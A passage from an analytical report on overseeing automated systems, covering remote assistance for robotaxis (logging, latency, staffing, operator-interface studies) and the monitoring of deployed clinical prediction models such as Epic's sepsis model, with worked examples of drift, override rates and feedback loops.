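6. The ADS checks the answer against its surroundings at that moment. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
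7. The company's systems log the exchange, and the operator disconnects.

This matches the process that nine teleoperation experts described to Wolf and Diermeyer for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). The experts did not settle whether the operator or the car should start the session, or whether the car should resume driving by itself afterwards or wait for the operator to hand back control.

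Waymo states in its letter that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an operator replies. A trace therefore needs to record both when the operator answered and when the car committed to a manoeuvre. Without both times, an investigator could blame an operator for advice that arrived too late to affect the manoeuvre.

Aurora starts recording when an operator opens the assistance software and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility adds every suggestion to the vehicle's log and records its operators' screens throughout their shifts. The screen recordings are meant for training and improving operations, but they also preserve what the operator saw. This is especially useful because May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streams to operators after a session ends.

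### When the answer is wrong

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, disputes this. According to the report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The summary comes from a critic of the industry, but if it is accurate, the car's check on remote advice failed to catch the kind of error it was meant to catch.

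This is probably because some answers are much easier to check than others. If an operator suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can detect her. But operators are asked to identify what the car is looking at when its own perception is uncertain, so the car has little to check their answer against. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that a bus has its stop sign out, and the operator answers that it doesn't. Driving past would pass a collision check because nothing is in the way, even though children may be about to cross.

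Markey's office asks whether the operator held a US driving licence, whether the picture was out of date, and why the car followed the advice. An investigator can answer the first question from a personnel file. Answering the others requires the image on the operator's screen with its capture time, the exact wording of the question put to the operator, and the car's estimate before and after the operator's answer. With those records, the investigator could tell whether the operator misread a clear picture or answered correctly about a bus whose sign came out a second later.

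As a safeguard, the car could require a second operator to confirm that a bus is not loading passengers before driving past it, but accept one operator's answer that it is loading. Stopping unnecessarily delays the taxi, while passing a bus that is loading could kill a child.

### Remote driving and the cost of delay

Six of the seven companies wrote that their operators can't drive a vehicle remotely. Tesla wrote in its letter of 26 March 2026 that remote driving is a last resort after other measures have failed. Operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. Once they have control, the car limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). The car also checks the quality of the connection and its own condition before accepting any commands.

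Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained operator in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it reaches the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The speed limits matter because the operator sees the road as it was a moment ago. The table shows how far a vehicle travels during the one-way delays that the companies reported to Markey's office.

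| Connection | Delay | Distance at 16 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100 to 140 ms | 0.4 to 0.6 m | 1.4 to 1.9 m |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | 0.7 m | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 ms | 1.1 m | 3.5 m |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 4.2 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.5 m | 4.6 m |
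| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.2 m | 6.9 m |

Tesla gave no figure, although it is the only one of the seven whose operators drive.

Commands also take time to get back to the car. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a driver in the car who takes one second to react just manages to stop in time. If the same driver were in a control room with Motional's delays of 300 milliseconds for the picture and 80 milliseconds for the command, the car would travel an extra 5.3 metres before braking and reach the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, and its figures are used here only because it reported delays in both directions. At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, the same driver with the same delays would stop in about 8 metres.

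A remote driver also has less information than a driver in the car, who can look around, hear a siren and feel the wheels slip. The remote driver sees only what the cameras cover, and sharper video needs more data, which can add to the delay. An operator who only advises the car relies on the same cameras, but missing a cyclist is less dangerous because the car still brakes by itself.

Waymo does not use remote assistance to avoid collisions, and its operators take seconds to reply. Markey's office therefore puts too much weight on latency when it argues that every millisecond counts for a vehicle in danger that needs guidance. Moving the operators from the Philippines to Arizona would save about a tenth of a second each way. The main danger is that advice that was right when the operator looked will be wrong when the car acts on it, since a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds.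 The car's final check has to catch outdated advice wherever the operator sits, and the operator's screen should show how old the picture is.

### How often operators step in

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators help, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate for remote driving. Federal crash reports can show that a Tesla under remote control hit something, but Tesla hasn't published the number of remote takeovers. One crash in 20 takeovers would be alarming, while one in 20,000 might be better than sending out a recovery driver.

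Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its software, because the cars send requests even when they could proceed and resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair objection to the raw count, but it doesn't apply to the share of requests in which an answer changed the car's plan, which Markey also asked for, or to the share of answers that turned out to be wrong. Motional reports in its letter that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The mix has changed, but the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

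Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the question is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe, not whether the robotaxi is autonomous. This seems right. A company's safety record already includes the effect of its operators' help, so it is a guide to future safety only while they keep giving equally good help.

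Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 operators on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but a backlog of requests built up in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for an operator to confirm this. Some stood at junctions while they waited and added to the congestion.

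Average staffing figures are a poor guide to a surge like this. If each answer takes 20 seconds and all 70 operators are free and qualified, they can answer 210 requests a minute. If 600 cars send requests at once, the last one waits nearly three minutes. A control-room screen can reduce the harm by ranking requests by the danger of waiting, so that a car blocking a fire station comes before one parked at the kerb. It can also group requests with the same cause. An operator could then clear hundreds of requests by confirming once that the lights are out in a whole district, but a wrong answer would affect hundreds of cars.

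### Measuring situation awareness and workload

Researchers who want to know whether a display works have to find out what the operator understood. The best-known way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the screens and ask questions. This is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. For the remote operator who connects to a car waiting for a cyclist, the questions might be:

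- Where is the cyclist? (perceiving)
- Why has the car stopped? (understanding)
- Where will the cyclist be in three seconds? (anticipating)

The researcher compares the answers with what was true in the simulation. If operators get 90% of the first kind of question right but only 40% of the second, the display is good at showing objects but bad at showing the car's reasons, a difference that would not be visible in a single overall score. The freezes interrupt the task, and people may start memorising what they expect to be asked about. The researcher can instead ask one question at a time while the task continues, and measure how long each answer takes. This is closer to real work but adds to the operator's load.

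Questionnaires are easier to run. In the short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to spare (the supply). The score is understanding − (demand − supply), so ratings of 6, 5 and 4 give 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. But people can't report what they failed to notice, so an operator who never saw a cyclist may sincerely rate their understanding 7.

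Eye tracking and performance are indirect measures of understanding. An operator can look at the cyclist without realising that she is why the car has stopped, or approve the right plan by luck. These measures are most useful alongside direct questions, because the combined results show whether the operator missed the cyclist, misunderstood her role, or understood it but chose badly.

The usual questionnaire for workload is NASA-TLX, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. A low score can mean that the display is clear or that the operator has stopped checking.

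The three experiments below measured workload, speed, usability and opinion. None tested situation awareness with direct questions, so the results are better evidence of how easy a screen is to use than of what operators understood.

### What experts want on the operator's screen

Wolf and Diermeyer collected 57 kinds of information from more than 60 existing displays and asked their nine experts which an operator needs. Four experts rated them for remote assistance and five for remote driving, on a scale where 0 means irrelevant, 1 nice to have and 2 necessary. The table gives some of the average ratings for the period when the operator is helping or driving.

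| Information | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Who is in control | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Car's predicted path | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Predicted collision | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| Steering angle | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Delay of the connection | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Software's confidence | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Explanation from the software | 0.50 | 0.60 |

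The experts rated explanations near the bottom. For remote driving, explanations scored 1.40 at handover and 0.60 once the operator was driving. The drop makes sense because a person who has taken over needs to know what went wrong but no longer depends on the software's plan. The low score for remote assistance is more surprising, since that operator has to judge a plan the car has proposed. The experts may have felt that the video shows the obstacle well enough. They were also rating information that stays on the screen, and a short message giving the reason for the request might have scored better.

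Each column gives the opinions of four or five people, and the groups differed in background. Wolf and Diermeyer suspect that the remote driving group had more experts from passenger transport, which could explain why that group cared more about talking to passengers. The ratings also do not show whether explanations would help operators catch errors.

The researchers then built a screen for remote assistance from every item that scored at least 1, apart from a few that their test scene didn't need. The screen left out confidence and explanations. Thirty-six people, 32 of them men, tried two versions online by clicking a path through a series of street photographs. One version always showed all the items, and the other showed fewer while the car was driving itself.

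| | Full display | Reduced display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 76.7 seconds | 64.8 seconds |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Clicks in the wrong place | 10 | 14 |
| People who preferred it | 4 | 11 |

The differences in time and usability were statistically significant, but practice probably explains much of them, because everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same scene with the reduced one. The two versions were also identical while participants were guiding the car, and 12 of the 36 participants saw no difference between them. Wolf and Diermeyer acknowledge that the order could have affected the results but still conclude that the display should adapt to each stage, which may be good design, though this test is weak evidence for it.

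The participants also rated connection delay (1.00 against 1.50) and the inside camera (0.56 against 1.25) lower than the experts did. They were clicking through photographs, so they didn't have to deal with a failing connection or look after passengers. Asking people what they need works better when the task includes situations where they would need it.

### Several cars at once

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how well one person can help several automated cars at once. In the simulation, the cars needed a path through roadworks on a three-lane road. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote operation each tried three ways of giving that path, with one, two, three and four cars needing help at the same time. They had two minutes to get all the cars through.

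| Method | What the operator does | Inputs per car at the default zoom | Workload (out of 20) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Picks one of the paths the software suggests | 3 | 6.06 | 82.47 |
| Waypoint guidance | Clicks points for the software to join | 7 | 7.95 | 65.16 |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws the path with the mouse | 10 | 9.74 | 58.48 |

Participants clearly preferred path planning, and with it cars spent the least time waiting for attention. Drawing paths was the worst method on most measures, and it fell further behind as more cars needed help. With four requests, participants left far more of them unresolved when drawing than with the other methods. (The abstract reports lower satisfaction with path planning, but lower scores on that scale were better.)

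Average workload rose from 5.50 with one request to 7.77 with two, 8.85 with three and 9.54 with four. The second request added the most, perhaps because operators then have to start dividing their attention. Participants could steer only one car at a time and watch one other on a smaller panel. With several requests, they directed more than a quarter of their gaze at the smaller panel and very little at the list of waiting cars. Operators have to remember any car that isn't on either panel, and one participant suggested that the screen switch to the most urgent case after a short warning.

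The preference for path planning may not hold when the software's suggestions are bad. Picking a suggestion is quicker than drawing a path by hand because the software has already worked out the options, but drawing forces the operator to look at the road. In the study, the software could still find workable paths, as it might if a car was capable of driving through the roadworks but had no legal permission to do so. If a car asks for help because it has misread the scene, its suggestions may all be bad. The experiment didn't include misleading suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have rejected them or picked the least bad one.

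Colley and colleagues treated distance from the lane centre partly as a sign of situation awareness, for which they used no dedicated scale. Path planning also did best on this measure, but its forward suggestions appear to follow the lanes, so even an inattentive operator would have scored well. The study also deliberately left out connection delay. Handling four simultaneous requests was already demanding on a perfect connection, which suggests that real operators should handle fewer.

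Real shifts also last much longer than these two-minute trials. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts. Those at May Mobility work seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Motional evaluates its operators partly on how quickly they connect and resolve a request. This is reasonable when a car is blocking traffic, but it could reward operators for approving the car's plan without checking it. Measuring wrong approvals alongside speed would show whether that happens.

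### Explaining a manoeuvre to a supervisor: evidence from ships

An experiment on ships tested explanations more directly, though ship supervisors have far more time than car supervisors do. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor of an automated ship must either approve a proposed manoeuvre or take control. The display gives a contrastive explanation of why the system chose this manoeuvre over another.

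The planner gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for things such as collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation and leaving the planned course, and picks the one with the lowest total. A second program then compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, and describes in words the penalty on which the chosen one did better by the largest margin. Suppose turning right has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 3 for the detour, a total of 5, while staying on course has a penalty of 9 for collision risk and none for the detour. The screen would then show that the turn passes the other ship at a greater distance.

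This reason is faithful, since it comes from the numbers that decided the manoeuvre, but it is one-sided. The program considers only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre did better, so the text never mentions the detour. The supervisor can see the change of course on the map and in a table. A second line showing the largest cost on which the alternative did better would help a supervisor who is looking for reasons to refuse.

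Four experienced officers each watched four simulated encounters. They rated the explanations as helpful for understanding the software, and especially liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information to decide. Their ratings also suggested an increased workload, which could slow their reactions. One officer ignored the explanation in the first scene because the path on the map was clear enough, while another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand, which would suit cars too, provided the operator has time to ask.

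The officers approved 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two approaching ships, where the officers wanted to radio the other crews and agree on a manoeuvre that the rules wouldn't normally allow. The explanation couldn't help there because the planner had no way to consider a radio call. This matters for the design of remote operation because a car's planner may also be unable to consider a road worker's wave or a police officer's instruction.

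The study cannot show that explanations improved decisions, because nobody supervised without them, it did not score refusals or approvals as right or wrong, and the officers could pause and rewind. Ratings from four people are not enough to support the conclusion that contrastive explanations are an effective method.

### What occupants need to know

Messages to people in a car can describe what it is doing ("The car is braking") or why ("Obstacle ahead"). *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in a driving simulator. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Drivers preferred hearing only why, and that improved their driving. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so choosing a display by how people felt about it would have ruled out the safest option.

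A more recent study, *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues, 2025), varied how much information the display gave. It showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of two journeys in an automated car. Half saw a minimal display like a satnav, and the others saw everything the car was processing and what it was about to do. In one journey, another car cut in dangerously close on a highway. In the other, the automated car slowed down on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and a school then came into view. At each stage, participants chose what they would do, from letting the car carry on to taking control.

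The amount of information made no statistically significant difference on the highway (p = 0.326) or in the suburb (p = 0.593). Among people who had been relaxed on the highway, 34.3% of those with the full display took over when the other car cut in, compared with 19.7% of those with the minimal one. Among people who were already alert, 33.3% took over with the full display and 51.5% with the minimal one. The groups were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

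The situation mattered much more. Going by the study's tables, about 37% of participants took over when the other car cut in, and about 12% when their own car slowed down in the suburb. Of those who had taken over, 76% on the highway and half in the suburb kept control in the next scene. Tanevska and colleagues report 75% to 100% for both settings, which doesn't match their own table.

The suburban takeovers were probably unnecessary, because the car was right to slow down near a school. The highway takeovers are harder to judge, because people can't tell from the pictures whether an automated car would brake sooner than a surprised driver could or not react at all. The study therefore measured how willing participants were to take over, not whether they took over when they should. Participants also chose from a list, with no time limit and no risk of a crash.

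A test of correct takeover needs some scenes in which the car fails and others in which it works correctly but looks odd. Suppose 100 people see both kinds. With one display, 60 take over when the car fails and 10 when it slows down for a school. With a second, 80 take over when it fails and 50 when it slows down for the school. People catch more failures with the second display but make five times as many needless interventions, some of which could be dangerous. A third display might make people feel so safe that only 30 take over when the car fails and 2 when it slows down, yet it could easily get the best ratings for comfort and trust.

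Researchers should also record how much time was left when the operator took over, and whether the steering or braking that followed could still have prevented a collision. In the Tempe crash, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. A study that recorded only whether she took over would have counted this as a success.

Passengers in a robotaxi can't take over, so it is reasonable to design the display mainly for comfort. A message such as "Waiting for a cyclist" may also stop someone from getting out into traffic. But passengers sometimes notice problems the car doesn't detect, such as smoke in the cabin or a coat caught in the door, and they need a way to report them. Tesla's riders can ask for help and talk to a remote operator. Motional's remote assistance operators have no access to the cabin's cameras or sound, which protects privacy but means passengers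 have to warn them some other way.

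## Monitoring a deployed system over many decisions

An analyst has to look at many decisions together to find some faults. For example, a single decision trace can show that the sepsis software scored one patient without a lactate result, but not that half the ward's lactate results have been missing since Tuesday, when someone changed the laboratory's connection to the health record.

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists what to watch, including changed inputs, missing values, calibration, excessive alerts, frequent overrides and problems in subgroups. The table gives an example of each.

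| Chart | Possible fault | Harmless explanation | Cases to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | The laboratory changed its units | Flu season brought in more feverish patients | Patients with the most unusual values |
| Missing values | A data connection broke | Doctors order the test less often | Patients scored without the value |
| Calibration | The model overestimates risk | Early treatment is preventing the illness | High-scoring patients who stayed well |
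| Alert volume | An update lowered the threshold | The ward has sicker patients | The first alerts after the jump |
| Overrides | Staff have stopped reading alerts | Staff are already treating the patients | A random sample of dismissed alerts |
| Subgroups | The model misses more cases in one group | The group is too small to tell | Missed cases in that group |

Every chart should mark the dates of software updates and link each point to the traces behind it. Suppose alerts double on the day of an update. An analyst opens 20 of the new ones and finds that they all list a temperature of 98. The software is probably reading Fahrenheit as Celsius, which the chart alone could not have shown.

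*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, separates changes in the patients from changes in workflow, such as data that arrives late or not at all. The two need different remedies. Refitting the model may help if the patients have changed, but if a data connection has broken, refitting would adapt the model to the faulty data.

### Measuring drift

A common measure of change in an input is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts patients into groups by their value for that input and compares each group's share now (aᵢ) with its share in a reference period (eᵢ):

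PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

If nothing has changed, the PSI is zero. Here it is for lactate, with missing results as a group of their own:

| Lactate | Reference period | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 40% | 0.081 |
| High | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Missing | 30% | 50% | 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.183 |

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests raising an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.25. That alarm would not go off here, even though a third of the normal results may have disappeared. A chart of missing values would make the problem obvious. The PSI is also noisy in small samples. With ten equal groups and only 50 patients a week, it averages about 0.2 even when nothing has changed, so it will regularly exceed 0.25 by chance.

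A calibration chart plots predicted risk against what happened, so it can show whether the predictions are still right, which input charts can't. If only 36 of 200 patients with a predicted risk of about 30% develop sepsis, instead of about 60, the model is overestimating risk in that range. Input charts update immediately, but the analyst has to wait for outcomes to update a calibration chart, and Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that reliable outcome data may not be readily available.

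Subgroup charts need a lot of data. Wong and colleagues checked version 2 of the Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences apart from those that followed each group's sepsis rate. But MetroHealth had only 30 sepsis cases among Asian patients in over a year. If the model caught 18 of them (60%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 75%, so a serious shortfall could easily go unnoticed.

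### Why an override rate can't be read alone

Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the software has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of those who have it) and 90% specificity (it leaves 90% of the others alone). It flags 40 of the 50 patients with the condition and 95 of the 950 without it. Only 40 of the 135 alerts, about 30%, are correct. Three wards could each dismiss 95 alerts, an override rate of 70%, in very different ways:

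| Ward | False alerts dismissed (of 95) | Correct alerts dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judge every alert correctly | 95 | 0 |
| Staff dismiss alerts at random | 67 | 28 |
| Staff dismiss every correct alert | 55 | 40 |

A steady override rate can also hide a change for the worse. If the condition becomes twice as common, the same software produces 170 alerts, of which 80 are correct. Staff who still dismiss 70% of alerts now dismiss 119. Only 90 alerts are false, so at least 29 of those dismissed are correct.

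The analyst therefore has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed. Reviewing a random sample is usually enough. If none of 60 sampled alerts turns out to be correct, probably fewer than 5% of all the dismissed alerts were correct.

### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

Successful treatment can make a correct alert look like a false alarm, both on a dashboard and in a rerun of past scores. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays stable, and the prediction later counts as an error.

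In the example above, suppose treatment prevents the event in 20 of the 40 correctly flagged patients. The dashboard would then show that 20 of 135 alerts were correct, or 15% instead of 30%. Sensitivity would seem to fall from 80% to 67%, because only 30 patients had the event and the software flagged 20 of them. The model hasn't changed, so a hospital that switched it off because of these figures would lose a tool that had just protected 20 people.

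Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (software's effect on the event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

The software lowered the event rate by 20 per 1,000, so its effect is −0.020, and it flagged 13.5% of patients. The corrected share is 0.148 + (0.020 ÷ 0.135) = 0.296, which rounds to the original 30%. In their simulations, when the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share was off by about 65% of its true value, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

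The hospital can't observe the 20 prevented events, so it has to estimate them from how well the treatment works. That estimate requires accounting for every reason some patients get treated and others don't. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't yet fit a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted. After several years of such decisions, a refitted model puts the chance of survival for these patients at zero, and every accuracy chart would look excellent.

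*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. If patients at each level of predicted risk have the same outcomes as before deployment, acting on the predictions has not helped them.

One way to avoid the problem is to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and test the model on them, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead and measuring patient outcomes. This is slow and expensive, but those outcomes matter most. Another option is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small errors over time until a slow decline becomes visible. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts the chart to allow for treatment,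 but its simulations suggest that detection may take longer when clinicians trust the model too much.

### The Epic sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that it would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the septic patients. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an alert had a 12% chance of being right.

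Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap between that and the Michigan team's result comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened.

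*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's response. Epic said that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, that hospitals need to tune the model first, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The threshold argument is weak because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss at least as many septic patients, and the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, since they had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. But the model flagged 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each one.

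The point about tuning has held up better. In version 2, released in 2022, Epic added local refitting and replaced billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis. The table compares the results, but the share of correct alerts depends on the threshold, which differed between studies.

| Version and study | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
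| Version 2, same four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues, per hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues, per score | 0.62 | About 4% |

In the newer study by Wong and colleagues, the four health systems ran version 1 silently while version 2 produced the alerts, so both versions scored the same patients. This is a good design, but it slightly favours version 2, because its alerts could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The effect is probably small, because sepsis rates did not differ significantly from historical ones. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy (AUC 0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

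Tuttle and colleagues' results show that a model's apparent performance depends heavily on what a dashboard counts. The model looks excellent when judged by hospital stay, but only modestly better than guessing when judged by individual score, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. A nurse who receives each alert experiences something close to the per-score result, while a hospital manager may see only the per-stay result. A chart is of little help to either of them unless it states which measure it uses.

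Results also vary by hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. In the newer study, version 2 also did worse at the two specialist centres than at the other two systems. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's figures. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

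### Whether explanations give an earlier warning

Some researchers suggest monitoring feature attributions over time because they might change before the model's performance falls. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example of a model that adds two inputs. In training, the first input ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. Later, the ranges swap. The totals look the same as before, so a chart of predictions shows no change, but the attributions for both inputs change clearly. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the same example.

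This shows that attributions can reveal a change that isn't visible in the predictions, but not that they are better than a chart of the inputs. Such a chart would detect the swap just as quickly, because neither input's new range overlaps its old one. If the model and the attribution baseline stay the same, attributions can change only when the inputs do. Their advantage would be that they give less weight to inputs the model hardly uses, which could reduce false alarms with 66 inputs. Attributions also can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the illness, such as a new infection that causes sepsis without a high temperature, because only patients' outcomes would reveal it.

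Once an analyst has noticed that a model's average prediction has changed, *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the change among subgroups of the inputs. For a sepsis model, it might trace most of a rise in scores to a larger share of patients over 80 with low blood pressure. This helps the analyst find a cause, but whether attributions would give an earlier warning of a change on a ward or in a vehicle fleet appears to be untested.

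### Leading and lagging indicators for vehicles

Crashes, the main lagging indicator, are hard to dispute but rare. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in a companion to Chapman's report, cite a calculation based on the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

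*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. It also cites a comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries than for human drivers. The total mileage is enough to judge common crashes, but even a perfect record over 200 million miles would not settle whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Totals also combine many software versions, so they could hide the effect of a dangerous update.

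Leading indicators, such as hard braking, near misses and requests for remote assistance, happen far more often than crashes, but their value depends on whether they predict them. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, and segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after allowing for road type, lanes and ramps.

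The link between hard braking and crashes was statistically significant in both states but much larger in Virginia. If the published model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues call the relationship strong, which is hard to accept for California. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crash data from several earlier years, so the study shows that some roads are persistently dangerous but doesn't show that hard braking increases before crashes do.

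*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights, which found that hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a dashboard should show where hard braking happens as well as how often.

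None of this shows that hard braking predicts crashes for an automated fleet. Human drivers brake hard mostly because something surprised them, while an automated car may do it because of a false detection. A developer can also lower the hard-braking rate by making the car less likely to brake. The one-second braking delay in Uber's Tempe car, for example, would have lowered that rate while making the car more dangerous.

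Perren and colleagues acknowledge that the link between leading indicators and crashes involving automated vehicles had not been established. They suggest checking what each trigger captures. If 10% of the events it records are collisions, 60% are clear risks such as near-collisions and 30% are false alarms, they count the trigger as seven times as useful as recording collisions alone. That is too generous, because it gives a near-collision the same weight as a collision before anyone has shown that near-collisions predict collisions. A better test would be whether hard braking or near misses under one software version predict the crash rate over that version's next few million miles.

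Requests for remote assistance are even harder to interpret. A fall in requests could mean that the software handles more situations correctly, or that it has become overconfident and no longer sends requests when it should. Outsiders also can't compare requests with crashes without figures from the companies.

### Have dashboards found faults?

It is hard to find public accounts from 2025 and 2026 of a dashboard catching a specific fault in a hospital or vehicle fleet. *State of the AI* (2026) describes one of the more developed systems, which monitors radiology software that a hospital built itself. The system emails IT staff about technical failures and shows usage, failures and data drift on weekly dashboards. Control charts mark when a count falls outside its usual range, and the team then investigates with its own scripts. This should catch a program that crashes or stops receiving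 images. Finding one that runs normally but gives wrong answers also requires someone to check its output against the diagnosis.

Many hospitals do much less. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that most of the institutions and research groups covered by its interviews monitored their models ad hoc. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on user complaints, audits and reports of harm. Vehicle operators may well have better dashboards, but they have little reason to publish the faults they find.

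The weaknesses of Epic's version 1 became widely known through a research paper published in June 2021, which used Michigan data ending in October 2019. A monthly chart of how many alerts were correct could have shown the problem well over a year earlier.

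## Vehicle recording rules and access to crash data

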